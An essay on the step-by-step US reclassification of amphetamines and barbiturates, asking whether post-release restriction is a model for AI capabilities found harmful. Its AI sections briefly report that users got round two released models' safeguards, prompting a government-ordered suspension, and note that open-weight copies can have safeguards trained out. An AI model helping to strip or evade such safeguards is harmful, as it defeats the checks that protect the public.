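# Restricting amphetamines and barbiturates after addiction harms emerged, and whether reclassification is a model for AI capabilities found harmful after release

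## What does it mean to reclassify a product already on sale?

Amphetamines, which stimulate the nervous system, and barbiturates, which sedate it, are synthetic drugs that became everyday medicines in the first half of the twentieth century. Companies sold both for decades under light rules, and governments moved them into stricter legal classes only after many users had become addicted. In a reactive reclassification like this, a government moves a product already on sale into a class with tighter rules on who may make, sell or have it, after harm or risk comes to light. The product usually stays legal. American doctors still prescribe amphetamine, but since 1971 it has been in Schedule II of the Controlled Substances Act, along with cocaine and morphine, according to Distillations' *Fast Times* (2012), a magazine history of the drug.

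The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of releasing new AI models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). (The US Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before its maker can sell it.) But the order President Trump signed on June 2 made review before release voluntary and gave the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. A month later the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

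In between, the government had restricted two models that were already in use. The Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to them after reports that users had got round their safeguards, and Anthropic took both offline for more than two weeks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). When no check is compulsory before release, a lot depends on how well restriction works afterwards. Governments have a long record of trying it with amphetamines and barbiturates.

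### The two drug families

Barbiturates act on GABA-A, a brain receptor that controls a channel into the nerve cell. When the channel opens, chloride flows in and the cell becomes less likely to fire. Barbiturates hold the channel open for longer, as *Anesthetic Considerations for Patients on Psychotropic Drug Therapies* explains. A low dose calms, a higher dose brings sleep, and a still higher dose brings anaesthesia or coma. Breathing weakens as the dose rises.

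Adolf von Baeyer made the parent compound of the barbiturates in the 1860s, but it had no medical use until 1903, when chemists found that one derivative, barbital, put people to sleep. It went on sale as Veronal. Phenobarbital followed in 1912 and also helped treat epilepsy. Joel Fort's 1964 survey *The Problem of Barbiturates in the United States of America*, one of the fullest accounts from before the drugs were firmly controlled, reports that chemists made some 2,500 barbiturates, of which perhaps 50 reached the market. Doctors prescribed them mostly for insomnia, but also for anxiety, for convulsions and before surgery. A tablet brought on something close to natural sleep within 20 to 60 minutes. The maker of one long-release barbiturate also recommended it for allergies, motion sickness, nausea and the menopause.

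Amphetamine has roughly the opposite effect. Nerve cells signal to one another by releasing chemicals such as dopamine and norepinephrine into the gap between them, then reabsorbing the chemicals. Amphetamines block the reabsorption, so the chemicals stay in the gap and keep stimulating the next cell, as *Epidemic of illicit drug use, mechanisms of action/addiction and stroke* describes. The user feels awake and often euphoric, blood pressure rises, and appetite falls.

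The Romanian chemist Lazar Edeleanu first made amphetamine in 1887 and put it aside. In 1929 Gordon Alles, a Los Angeles chemist looking for an asthma medicine, had a doctor inject him with 50 milligrams. Alles noted a clear nose, a "feeling of well being" and a sleepless night, but the drug was a disappointing asthma treatment. The Philadelphia firm Smith, Kline and French began selling amphetamine in another form, the Benzedrine inhaler, in 1931 or 1932 (accounts differ). The inhaler was a decongestant that anyone could buy without a prescription. The firm bought the rights to Alles's compounds in 1934 and introduced Benzedrine pills in 1937.

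It was not settled what the pills were for, and Distillations describes how the company decided. Amphetamine kept people with narcolepsy awake and seemed to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease, but there were few such patients. Mild depression offered a far bigger market. The company wrote to 90,000 doctors that the drug's main use would be "in improving mood", and its advertisements described the mildly depressed patient so loosely that the description would have fitted a large share of the people in any family doctor's waiting room. Weight loss became another big use after the Second World War, when the American and British forces had issued the pills to keep soldiers awake.

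At that time no government body had to approve a drug before sale. But the company needed the American Medical Association's permission to advertise in its journals, and commissioned a safety study to get it. The study dealt mainly with blood pressure. Nobody tested whether people who took the pills for months could stop.

### How common they became

*Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions* (Nachlis, 2018), a history of attempts to regulate these medicines, reports that American prescriptions peaked at more than 25 million a year for stimulants and about 55 million a year for sedatives and sleeping drugs. Prescriptions for minor tranquilizers such as Valium, a newer group that partly replaced both, later exceeded 100 million a year. In most years of the period, about a fifth of American adults took a drug from one of these groups, and around 60 percent of users were women.

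American manufacturers made 852,000 pounds of barbiturates in 1960, which Fort calculated was enough for 6 billion small tablets, or 33 for every person in the country. In 1962, the FDA estimated amphetamine production at 8 billion pills a year.

Eight billion amphetamine pills for 25 million prescriptions comes to 320 pills per prescription, which is hard to believe, so many of the pills must have reached people some other way. Some doctors handed out pills themselves. *A Speedy History of America's Addiction to Amphetamine*, in Smithsonian magazine, describes how the journalist Susanna McBee went undercover to several diet doctors in 1969 and left the first with hundreds of amphetamine pills after a three-minute examination. Other legally made pills were diverted into unauthorised sale. Senator Thomas Dodd, who led a Senate inquiry into juvenile delinquency, estimated that five billion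 amphetamine and barbiturate pills were diverted each year. A senator's estimate is probably rough, but the gap between amphetamine production and prescriptions suggests that diversion was large.

Sources also disagree on the number of users. The New Atlantis' *The Downer About Uppers*, which draws on the historian Nicolas Rasmussen, reports that nearly seven million Americans, or one adult in twenty, took amphetamine on prescription in 1970, and that illicit use brought the total close to ten million. Smithsonian magazine gives 9.7 million for prescription users alone. That figure appears to include illicit users, so the lower one seems safer for prescription use.

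### Why addiction so often began with a doctor

Tolerance develops when the body adapts to a drug, so the same dose has less effect and the user needs more. Physical dependence develops when the body adapts further and no longer works normally without the drug. Withdrawal is the illness a dependent person gets after they stop taking the drug. An overdose is a dose large enough to poison the user.

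Withdrawal from barbiturates can be more dangerous than taking them at a steady dose. Symptoms start eight to sixteen hours after the last tablet, and in severe untreated cases they progress to convulsions on the second day and delirium on the third. Doctors in the 1960s therefore reduced addicted patients' doses by a tenth of a gram a day rather than stopping the drug at once. A rule that cut off supply overnight would have endangered dependent patients. Overdose kills mainly by stopping breathing, and alcohol adds to the effect. Fort gives a figure of 3,000 or more American deaths a year from barbiturates, many of them suicides. Amphetamine could cause dependence, raised blood pressure and, in some heavy users, paranoid psychosis.

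Addiction to these drugs often began with a doctor's prescription. A patient who felt anxious or could not sleep got tablets that worked the same night. After some weeks of rising doses, the patient tried to stop and felt anxious and shaky. These withdrawal symptoms resembled the original complaint, so patient and doctor both had reason to think it had returned and that more tablets would help. Refills were easy to get. Of the 166 million American prescriptions for mood-altering and sedative drugs in 1965, 108 million were refills, according to *The abuse of psychotropic drugs*, and general practitioners wrote about three quarters of the total.

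Many doctors did not believe there was a problem. Fort quotes one who had prescribed barbiturates to thousands of patients over thirty years and had "never seen a single case of addiction". Another physician guessed that between 10 and 25 percent of habitual sleeping-pill users were addicted without suspecting it. Fort thought it indisputable that part of the problem, probably a large part, came from medical treatment, but had no national survey to measure it. The claim that prescriptions started much of the addiction is therefore well founded as an account of how people became addicted, but nobody at the time could say how much of the addiction began that way.

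### Four kinds of control

A regulator may learn that a medicine already on sale is addictive. If the danger is too serious to ignore and the drug is too useful to ban, the regulator can only "restrict its use somehow", a phrase Nachlis takes from the medical historian Harry Marks. The available controls differ in whom they act on.

- **Warning.** The maker must change the label or the advertising. The product stays as easy to get as before. Nachlis rates this as a weak tool, since it changes what doctors read and leaves them free to prescribe as they like.
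- **Prescription-only sale.** The buyer needs a doctor's permission. This stops people from treating themselves, and it works as well as the doctor's judgement does. If the doctor is where the trouble starts, or one prescription allows endless refills, it achieves little.
- **Limits on supply.** The government licenses makers and sellers, requires records of every transaction, or sets a production quota, a ceiling on how much of the drug companies may make in a year. A quota holds whatever individual doctors decide, but it can also leave patients with a real need short.
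- **Removal from the market.** Legal sale ends. Regulators seldom go this far. They lose a medicine that probably helps some people, and where they approved it themselves they also have to admit that they missed something.

Reclassification moves a product from lighter controls to stricter ones, and a strict class usually combines several. For example, a Schedule II drug needs a prescription that cannot be refilled, and its manufacturers must stay within a quota. These controls are forms of post-marketing regulation, which covers products the regulator has already allowed on the market. Pre-release review is the test a product must pass first. In Nachlis's account, the FDA became very strong at pre-release review but stayed weak at post-marketing regulation, and restricting amphetamines and barbiturates was a post-marketing task.

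### What an AI model is, and where it runs

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, translating, programming or answering medical questions, whereas older software did one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, is about these models. A developer trains a model by having a computer process an enormous amount of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's answers are good. The finished model consists mostly of those numbers.

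Developers don't program a model's abilities one at a time, so a capability such as finding flaws in software can appear without anyone having planned it. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the report's statement that how models acquire new capabilities "is often difficult to predict, even for developers". This is the closest similarity to the drugs. Smith, Kline and French studied blood pressure and missed addiction, and an AI company can likewise test for the dangers it has thought of and release a model that has another. An important difference is that amphetamine is a single substance with a fairly fixed set of effects, whereas a model's dangerous capability may be one among thousands of harmless ones. A regulator would have to decide whether to restrict the capability or the whole model.

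How far a restriction can reach depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that its maker owns or rents, and users send it requests over the internet without ever holding a copy. The maker can record requests, refuse some of them, close an account, add a safeguard classifier (a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones), or switch the model off for everyone at once. This makes a hosted model like a medicine that patients can take only at the manufacturer's own clinic, and it gives the maker more control than any drug regulator had over barbiturates already in people's homes.

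When a maker releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own machines out of the maker's sight, and alter it, including by training out its safeguards. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes in its summary of the safety report that misuse of these models is especially hard to prevent and trace. The maker can take down the download page, but the copies people already have will still work. Unlike the pills in bathroom cabinets, which people eventually use up after production is cut, these copies do not run out.

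## How did US law tighten control step by step?

Congress, the courts and the FDA tightened control of amphetamines and barbiturates in stages between 1938 and the early 1970s. They started with rules for drug labels and ended with limits on how much a company could make. To see what each stage changed for a patient, suppose a doctor writes a prescription on June 1 for 30 tablets of Dexedrine, a brand of amphetamine, at one tablet a day, marked "refill as needed".

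### Labels and pharmacies

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required makers to label drugs so that ordinary people could use them safely. The Act did not create a class of prescription-only medicines, but the FDA built a prescription rule on the labeling requirement. The agency reasoned that no label could make certain drugs, including amphetamines and barbiturates, safe for self-treatment, so its 1938 regulations allowed patients to use them only under a doctor's or dentist's supervision. *Drug Abuse Control Under FDA, 1938-1968*, by the FDA historian Swann, traces the federal distinction between prescription and over-the-counter medicines to those regulations. Narcotics already had separate rules.

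The FDA enforced the rule through the offence of misbranding, which includes selling a drug whose label lacks something the law requires. A company that marked its bottles for sale on prescription no longer had to print full directions for the public. According to Nachlis, companies responded by marking nearly everything they made that way, so pharmacists could not tell from the label which drugs the FDA thought dangerous. It was also unclear whether the FDA had any power over pharmacists, because its authority was based on trade between states and pharmacists usually sold to people who lived nearby.

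The Supreme Court settled that point in January 1948, in a case about a different drug, the infection treatment sulfathiazole. Jordan James Sullivan, a druggist in Columbus, Georgia, had bought the drug from a wholesaler in the same state, who had bought it from outside the state. Sullivan took a dozen tablets from the properly labelled bottle, put them in a pill box that carried the drug's name but no directions or warnings, and sold them. The trial court imposed a $200 fine and two years' probation, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Misbranding of sulfathiazole tablets*, but an appeal court overturned the conviction. The Supreme Court restored it in *United States v. Sullivan* (1948), holding that the Act's requirements applied to a drug from its first shipment between states until it reached the consumer, even though this sale was local and came more than six months after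 the shipment. According to Swann, FDA action against illegal sales grew significantly after the ruling.

In 1950, a patient taking Dexedrine needed a prescription for the first 30 tablets, and a druggist who sold them without one risked a federal charge. The rules on refills were less clear because the statute did not yet specify who had to authorise them.

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 215* (October 1951), better known as the Durham-Humphrey Amendment after its sponsors, two former pharmacists, wrote the prescription rule into statute. The rule covered habit-forming drugs, drugs too toxic or otherwise harmful to take without medical supervision, and new drugs that the FDA had approved only for supervised use. To dispense them, pharmacists needed a written prescription, or an oral one that they promptly wrote down and filed. Makers had to print a warning on the label that federal law prohibited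 sale without a prescription. Putting that warning on any other drug now also counted as misbranding, so companies could no longer use it on everything.

The 1951 law set no limit on how many refills a doctor could authorise, or for how long. Some patients refilled open-ended prescriptions for years, according to the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Drug Abuse Control Amendments of 1965* (1965). But a pharmacist could refill a prescription only if the prescriber had authorised it, either on the original or in a later oral order that the pharmacist wrote down, so Nachlis is only half right in writing that the law permitted unlimited refills.

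The law took effect on April 26, 1952. A pharmacist who received the Dexedrine prescription that June could refill it for as long as the patient came back, because the doctor had written "refill as needed". Without those words, the pharmacist would have had to ask the doctor first.

### Inspectors under cover

The FDA's inspectors had to enforce these controls. Most were college-educated scientists, and police work was new to them. From the 1940s to the 1960s, they spent more effort on barbiturates and amphetamines than on all other drugs combined.

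To test a pharmacy, an inspector posed as a patient and tried to buy pills illegally. If the pharmacist sold them, the FDA went through the shop's records. Swann gives some of the findings. One drug store in Johnson City, Tennessee, could not account for more than 180,000 barbiturate capsules. In another case, someone obtained 61 refills of a single barbiturate prescription, three of them after the patient had died of barbiturate poisoning. A woman in Kansas City got more than 40 refills, many by mail order, without her doctor's knowledge, and barbiturates eventually killed her too. Some doctors were also suppliers. An inspector bought 55,000 amphetamine tablets from one physician in four purchases within a month.

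People also sold pills in cafés, truck stops, flophouses and weight-loss salons, where it didn't help inspectors to pose as patients. In the 1950s the FDA began holding training conferences on undercover work, which included truck-driving lessons. Inspectors wore wire recorders in holsters under their coats. One drove a tank truck for several months to catch a travelling "doctor" who handed out amphetamines from a car. Between 1960 and 1965 the agency prosecuted more cases against such sellers than against pharmacies. Swann attributes the change partly to better self-policing by pharmacists after 1951 and partly to the growth of recreational drug use.

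Enforcement was small relative to the illegal trade. The FDA secured 1,300 convictions from 1952 to 1962, about 120 a year nationwide, and a presidential commission found in 1963 that only 40 inspectors were investigating illicit sales. The inspectors had no police powers, so one who had evidence of an illegal sale needed the local U.S. attorney to obtain the legal papers and then a U.S. marshal to make the arrest. The Senate committee noted that this usually took days and that sellers frequently escaped in the meantime.

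### Records and a limit on refills

The U.S. Congress' *Drug Abuse Control Amendments of 1965* (1965) allowed inspectors to carry guns, serve warrants, make arrests and seize drugs. The law also required records that inspectors could use to detect diversion. Everyone who made or supplied amphetamines or barbiturates had to count their stock on the day the law took effect, then record what they made, received and sold. Each record had to include the date, the quantity, and the name and address of the other party to any transaction. They had to keep the records for three years and show them to inspectors, who could also enter factories, warehouses and vehicles and take samples.

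These records make an audit simple. Opening stock plus purchases, minus recorded sales, should equal what is on the shelf. If a pharmacy starts with 5,000 capsules, buys 40,000 and can document sales of 25,000, it should have 20,000 left. If the inspector counts only 2,000, the other 18,000 are unaccounted for. A pharmacy could not easily hide a purchase, because the wholesaler also recorded it.

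The law added little work for honest businesses. Congress prescribed no special forms, and the Senate committee thought pharmacists already kept the necessary records for other reasons. The law also made prosecution easier because it covered sales within a single state, so prosecutors no longer had to show that a particular pill had crossed a state line.

Doctors kept most of their freedom. Only the few who regularly dispensed these drugs to their patients for a charge had to keep records. The committee was "reluctant to impose any controls whatsoever" on how doctors prescribed, but it made an exception for refills. From February 1, 1966, a prescription for one of these drugs expired after six months and allowed at most five refills. The limits also applied to prescriptions written before that date. The committee thought a doctor should at least know that a patient was still seeking the drug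 after six months.

The patient who brought in the Dexedrine prescription in June 1966 could therefore get 30 tablets and five refills, or 180 tablets, and the prescription expired on December 1 regardless of what the doctor had written on it. But the doctor could renew it by telephone for up to five more refills, and the law did not require the doctor to see the patient first.

The 1965 law banned possession of the pills but exempted patients and other users who had them for personal or household use. The government had to prove that the exemption did not apply. An illegal seller faced up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine for a first offence, or up to two years and $5,000 if an adult sold to someone under 21.

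Congress named only barbiturates and amphetamines in the 1965 law. It let the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department included the FDA, add any other drug that had a "potential for abuse" because of its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect. The Senate committee explained that a drug met this test if its known effects made it reasonable to expect significant diversion, significant use against medical advice, or a danger to health or safety. The committee said the Secretary should not have to wait "until a number of lives have been destroyed". The Secretary could therefore add a drug before it had caused the kind of harm that amphetamines and barbiturates already had.

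Early in 1966 the FDA and a committee of eight outside experts proposed extending the law to 17 more drugs: nine depressants, two stimulants and six hallucinogens. By April 1968 the law covered several hundred products.

### From the FDA to the Justice Department

A new arm of the FDA, the Bureau of Drug Abuse Control, enforced the 1965 law. It started with about 200 staff and had nearly 400 by 1967. Its agents took an eight-week criminology course at the University of California, Berkeley, with classes in drug chemistry and weapons. The bureau and state officials agreed that the states would oversee retail pharmacies while the bureau pursued manufacturers, wholesalers and street dealers.

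Swann reports that in a little over two years the bureau made more than 1,300 arrests, closed 43 secret laboratories and used audits to remove nearly 600 million tablets from the market. The FDA had won about as many convictions in the whole decade before 1962 as the bureau made arrests. But if Senator Dodd's estimate of five billion diverted pills a year was roughly right, the tablets removed equaled only about 6 percent of two years' diversion.

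Splitting drug enforcement between agencies caused trouble. The FDA's agents could act against stimulants, sedatives and hallucinogens but not against heroin or marijuana. Those belonged to the Federal Bureau of Narcotics in the Treasury Department, whose agents had no authority over the drugs the FDA policed. Dealers sold both kinds, so an FDA agent trying to buy LSD might well be dealing with someone who also sold marijuana. In April 1968 President Johnson merged the FDA's enforcement bureau with the Federal Bureau of Narcotics to form the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs in the Justice Department. Most of the FDA did not regret losing its enforcement role. The agency still judged whether the drugs were safe and effective, and Justice took over preventing their diversion to the illegal market.

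### How scheduling works

The *Comprehensive Drug Abuse Prevention and Control Act of 1970* replaced the separate laws with one system. Its second part, the Controlled Substances Act, sets up five ranked classes called schedules, and a drug's schedule determines most of the rules that apply to it. Congress wrote the first lists and gave the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, the power to add a drug, move it to another schedule or remove it. The Attorney General could then move amphetamine to a stricter schedule by regulation, without another Act of Congress.

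The Attorney General could start the process alone, at the request of the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, or on a petition from any interested party, such as a manufacturer. Before proposing to control a drug, the Attorney General had to gather data and ask the Secretary for a written scientific and medical evaluation, with a recommended schedule. The Secretary's recommendations were binding on scientific and medical matters, and if the Secretary recommended against control, the Attorney General could not control the drug. Otherwise the Attorney General decided whether there was substantial evidence of potential for abuse. If there was, the Attorney General proposed a rule and offered a formal hearing, where a company could contest the evidence. The law made exceptions for drugs that a treaty required the United States to control and for certain chemical ingredients, but Congress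 added a general emergency route only later.

The Act lists eight factors for the Attorney General to consider:

1. the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
2. scientific evidence of its effects on the body
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it
4. how people have abused it in the past and how they abuse it now
5. how widespread, long-lasting and serious that abuse is
6. the risk to public health
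7. its tendency to cause psychological or physical dependence
8. whether it is an immediate precursor, a chemical that manufacturers turn directly into a drug already under control

Congress gave the factors no weights and set no thresholds, so two officials could look at the same evidence and disagree. Officials can assess a drug's history of abuse only after people have abused it, but researchers can study its effects and, to some extent, its tendency to cause dependence before it goes on sale. Congress made some use of this early evidence by requiring the Secretary to inform the Attorney General if a company applied to sell a new stimulant, sedative or hallucinogen that appeared to have abuse potential.

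To put a drug in a particular schedule, the Attorney General had to make the findings that Congress had laid down for it.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use in the US | Dependence that abuse may cause | Examples from the 1970 lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None, and no accepted safety even under medical supervision | No separate finding | Heroin, LSD, marijuana |
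| II | High | Yes, possibly with severe restrictions | Severe | Opium, methadone, injectable methamphetamine |
| III | Less than in I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical, or high psychological | Amphetamine, most barbiturates |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited | Phenobarbital, barbital, meprobamate |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited | Medicines with small amounts of codeine |

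Medical use is the clearest boundary between schedules. A drug with a high potential for abuse belongs in Schedule I if it has no accepted medical use, and in Schedule II if it has one. The lower schedules are defined by comparison with those above them. Regulators can judge whether a drug's potential for abuse is "less than the drugs in Schedule II" only after someone has decided which drugs are in Schedule II, so the first lists that Congress drew up influenced every later decision.

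Those first lists placed fairly light controls on the drugs that had prompted the laws of 1951 and 1965. Amphetamine and most barbiturates went into Schedule III, and phenobarbital and barbital into Schedule IV. Schedule IV also included the tranquilizer meprobamate, sold as Miltown and Equanil, but Valium and Librium were not on any list. Schedule III and IV prescriptions could be refilled up to five times within six months, the same limit as in 1965.

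Users lost the protection they had under the 1965 law. Possessing any controlled drug became an offence punishable by up to a year in prison, unless the person had obtained it from a doctor or other authorised practitioner, or with a valid prescription. Labels on drugs in Schedules II to IV had to warn patients that giving the drug to anyone else was a crime.

### What Schedule II adds

Under the Act, every maker, distributor and dispenser of controlled drugs had to register each year with the Attorney General. A company could register to make a Schedule III drug unless the Attorney General found that this would be against the public interest, but it could register to make a Schedule II drug only if the Attorney General found that this was in the public interest. Having fewer factories would reduce the number of places from which drugs could be diverted to illegal use, so one consideration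 was whether a limited number of bulk manufacturers could supply the country's legitimate needs while still competing with each other.

A pharmacy that wanted to buy a Schedule II drug from a wholesaler had to use an order form that the government issued with the pharmacy's name already on it. The pharmacy kept a duplicate for two years and the wholesaler kept the original, so an inspector could compare them. For drugs in lower schedules, ordinary business records were enough. A registered supplier who knowingly shipped a Schedule II drug without the form faced up to four years in prison.

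Each year, the Attorney General had to set a national production quota for each Schedule I or II substance, equal to the estimated amount needed for the country's medicine, research and industry, for lawful exports and for reserve stocks. The quota limited the quantity of the substance, not the number of pills, so companies could not get around it by changing the size of their tablets.

Each manufacturer then applied for its own quota. If the individual quotas came to more than the national ceiling, the Attorney General had to reduce them all in the same proportion. For example, if the ceiling were 10,000 kilograms and three companies had quotas of 6,000, 4,000 and 2,500, the total would be 12,500, so each quota would fall to 80 percent, leaving 4,800, 3,200 and 2,000 kilograms. A company that had already made more than its reduced quota lost the excess from the next year's quota. One that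 ran short could apply for an increase during the year.

A quota limits diversion only if the estimate of need is sound. In setting each company's quota, the Attorney General had to consider the company's current rate of sales and the trend in national sales. If doctors prescribed too freely, sales would be high and so would the apparent need. The quota therefore partly depended on doctors' habits, unless the Attorney General was prepared to say that they were prescribing too much.

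Finally, a pharmacist could not refill a Schedule II prescription at all, and outside an emergency the prescription had to be in writing.

Moving a non-narcotic drug, such as an amphetamine or barbiturate, from Schedule III to Schedule II did not increase the penalty for selling it illegally. The maximum for a first offence was five years in prison and a $15,000 fine in both schedules. Almost all the differences between the schedules were in the rules for legal manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacists and prescriptions. Focusing on legal suppliers made sense for drugs whose illegal supply came largely from legal factories.

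### The moves to Schedule II

Congress put amphetamines in Schedule III in 1970, and they moved to Schedule II in 1971. Nachlis says barbiturates followed in 1972, but the Drug Enforcement Administration dates their move to November 1973. The agency's date is safer because it runs the scheduling system. The barbiturate move covered only amobarbital, pentobarbital and secobarbital, and left phenobarbital in Schedule IV.

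In June 1972, a pharmacist could not refill a Dexedrine prescription, even one marked "refill as needed". A patient prescribed 30 tablets at a time needed a new written prescription for each supply, so getting 180 tablets took six prescriptions, where one had been enough in 1966. But Congress had not limited the number of tablets per prescription, so a doctor could still write one for all 180.

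## Why did firm control take three decades?

In 1928 the researcher Pohlisch described the illness that follows barbiturate withdrawal. Until then doctors had thought the drugs were not addictive, according to the Bulletin on Narcotics (1957), a United Nations journal. The main barbiturates reached Schedule II in 1973, 45 years later. Even counting from 1939, when the American Medical Association's journal took up barbiturate misuse, firm control took more than three decades.

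Officials took time to learn that the drugs were harmful, and then more time to act. The harms of barbiturates were largely known by 1950, so most of the delay in controlling them was in acting. Amphetamine took longer to understand, and in 1956 medical experts and enforcement officials still generally agreed that it was not addictive.

### What doctors knew, and when

The first American warnings about barbiturates concerned deaths. In 1939 and 1940 the Association's journal published two studies by W. E. Hambourger of their "promiscuous use", one on suicides and the other on hospital records, both cited in Rasmussen's *Controlling “America’s Opium”* (2017). A 1940 survey by the Association found only one case of barbiturate addiction in 15,000 hospital admissions, according to a congressional report reprinted in the Bulletin on Narcotics' *Illicit traffic in narcotics, barbiturates and amphetamines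 in the United States* (1956). Acute barbiturate poisoning was far more common, at about one admission in 2,000 by an estimate in the New York Academy of Medicine's *Report on Barbiturates* (1956). Doctors could blame an overdose on the patient's despair or carelessness. Addicted patients with a steady supply of pills had no reason to go to hospital.

Harris Isbell, a doctor with the US Public Health Service, supplied the missing evidence. He worked at a federal research centre inside a large prison hospital in Lexington, Kentucky. The centre's subjects were prisoners who had been addicted to narcotics, so researchers could study addiction and withdrawal under controlled conditions (National Institute on Drug Abuse, *Annotated Bibliography of Papers From the Addiction Research Center*, 1978). Others had already seen convulsions in dogs after barbiturate withdrawal, and in 1948 Isbell and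 two colleagues reported the same in people. Patients who stopped abruptly after taking 12 grains or more a day for several weeks had convulsions and acute psychotic reactions. Two papers devoted to barbiturate addiction followed in 1950, one of them an experimental study, and that April the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Sleeping Pills Declared Worse Than Morphine".

Twelve grains is about 0.8 grams, or eight capsules of a common size. The Lexington work showed that barbiturates could cause physical dependence at several times the usual dose, but it could not establish how many people were taking that much at home.

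In 1956 the New York Academy of Medicine's public health committee accepted that true addiction to barbiturates could follow long use of high doses, but wrote that such conditions "do not commonly occur". It compared daily use at ordinary doses to a coffee or tobacco habit, and called the number of addicts insignificant because doctors seldom met them. Of 919 barbiturate poisonings in New York City in 1954, only 36 were reportedly in addicts, but TIME gave an estimate of at least 50,000 confirmed addicts nationwide. Neither figure came from a survey of users, and the committee admitted that it had no reliable data on addiction. Its argument from doctors' experience was weak, since a dependent patient who keeps getting refills looks much like any other patient.

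The definition of addiction also mattered. The New York committee reserved the word for physical dependence and called emotional dependence "habituation". Isbell preferred to define addiction as compulsive use that harms the user or society. Stopping amphetamine does not cause convulsions, so the drug fit the committee's definition poorly, though it fit Isbell's much better. This may be why the congressional witnesses of 1956 could agree that amphetamine was not addictive but that people abused it as readily as barbiturates.

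Deaths were easier to count. Between 1939–43 and 1950–54, average annual deaths from barbiturates rose from 3.6 to 6.5 per million people in the United States and from 7.4 to 24.3 per million in New York City. About two thirds of the deaths were suicides. The committee agreed that poisoning was now a public health problem but doubted that doctors could prevent many of the suicides, since patients seldom announced their plans and could find other means.

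### Numbers nobody could check

Officials had even less idea how many pills went astray. The FDA estimated the total at 8 billion amphetamine tablets a year and claimed that at least half went into the illicit market. Rufus King, a critic of American drug policy, argued in *The Drug Hang Up, America's Fifty-Year Folly* that the agency's numbers were "easy to puff" because the two largest makers of these drugs refused to release any production data. June (2018) reports in *Protecting Some and Policing Others* that other official estimates from the start of the decade were between 5 and 6 billion tablets. Depending on the estimate, half the total would be anywhere from 2.5 billion to 4 billion tablets.

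The barbiturate figures had a firmer basis, but officials presented them in ways that exaggerated the trend. The 1956 congressional report converted the 798,000 pounds made in 1954 into 18 doses for every American. The 852,000 pounds made in 1960 were converted into 33 capsules each. Production had risen by only 7 percent, but the reported number of doses per person almost doubled, mainly because the first calculation assumed capsules of one and a half grains and the second assumed capsules of one grain.

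King's best example is about truck drivers. Throughout the campaign for a new law, officials blamed amphetamines for highway crashes. At the 1965 hearings, a trucking industry witness told Congress that he had asked the Interstate Commerce Commission for its records. In seven years, with about 25,000 truck accident reports a year, the Commission had found 13 accidents with a provable link to amphetamines and 40 with a suspected one. The witness then produced summaries of 14 proven cases. In nine of them, investigators had only found pills on the driver, and in the other five someone had observed intoxication. On the same day, the Commission wrote to the committee that drug use by drivers was extensive and frequently caused accidents.

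The problem may have been larger than the low count suggests, because the Commission depended on local police, many of whom did not know to look for drugs. Still, the count shows that Congress was legislating on a claim nobody had measured.

A CBS television journalist named McMullen produced better evidence of how easily pills could be diverted to the black market. He rented a mail drop in New York, printed letterheads for a company called McMullen Services, and ordered from drug manufacturers. A dozen sent him more than a million barbiturate and amphetamine tablets for a total of $628. According to King, the tablets might have fetched $500,000 on the black market. The purchases show that manufacturers hardly checked who was buying, though one man's orders aren't enough to estimate how many pills were diverted nationally.

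These gaps slowed reform because opponents could always ask for proof. In 1963 a presidential commission on drug abuse acknowledged internally that it lacked the data to make the strongest case for limiting prescriptions. The records that could have measured diversion became compulsory only in 1966, because requiring them took a control law, and officials needed the figures to win one.

### A remedy from 1945

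The lack of data only partly explains the delay, because a workable rule had been available since the 1940s. In 1943 New York City's health department asked the Academy's committee whether to ban refills of barbiturate prescriptions. The committee said no, reasoning that a ban would be hard on people with epilepsy, who needed the drugs continuously, and that someone set on suicide could still get the drugs by going from one doctor to another.

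Two years later, as poisonings and reports of illicit trade increased, the committee changed its mind. It proposed that pharmacists refill a prescription only if the doctor had authorised a stated number of refills with a minimum interval between them, and never after six months. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacists would keep records. The city adopted most of this by the end of 1947 and cut the six-month limit to three. Congress enacted similar national rules in 1965, twenty years after the committee's proposal.

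New York's experience also showed the limits of a weakly enforced rule. The city had 20 inspectors to cover 4,000 pharmacies and 500 wholesalers and packagers, and they had many other duties. Its death rate was still 25.9 per million in 1954, about four times the national rate. The committee blamed poor enforcement and the lack of similar rules in neighbouring areas. Only 13 states had adopted a model law based on its proposals. Even so, the committee opposed giving responsibility to a federal bureau and wanted the states to act first.

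### Strong at the gate, weak beyond it

Nachlis attributes the slow response to how the FDA grew, which was through laws Congress passed after disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, poisoned its users, and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act followed in 1938. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960, and the Kefauver-Harris Amendments followed in 1962. After each disaster, the public and Congress asked why the drug had been on sale at all, so the reforms mostly improved testing before sale. Only three of the 14 main provisions of the 1962 amendments dealt with drugs already on the market.

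Nachlis sees this as a trade in which companies accepted long, expensive testing and the government largely left them, their doctors and their customers alone once a drug was approved. The agency's staff had reason to keep to it, because a drug that killed people soon after approval could ruin the FDA's reputation, while one that slowly made some patients dependent was unlikely to.

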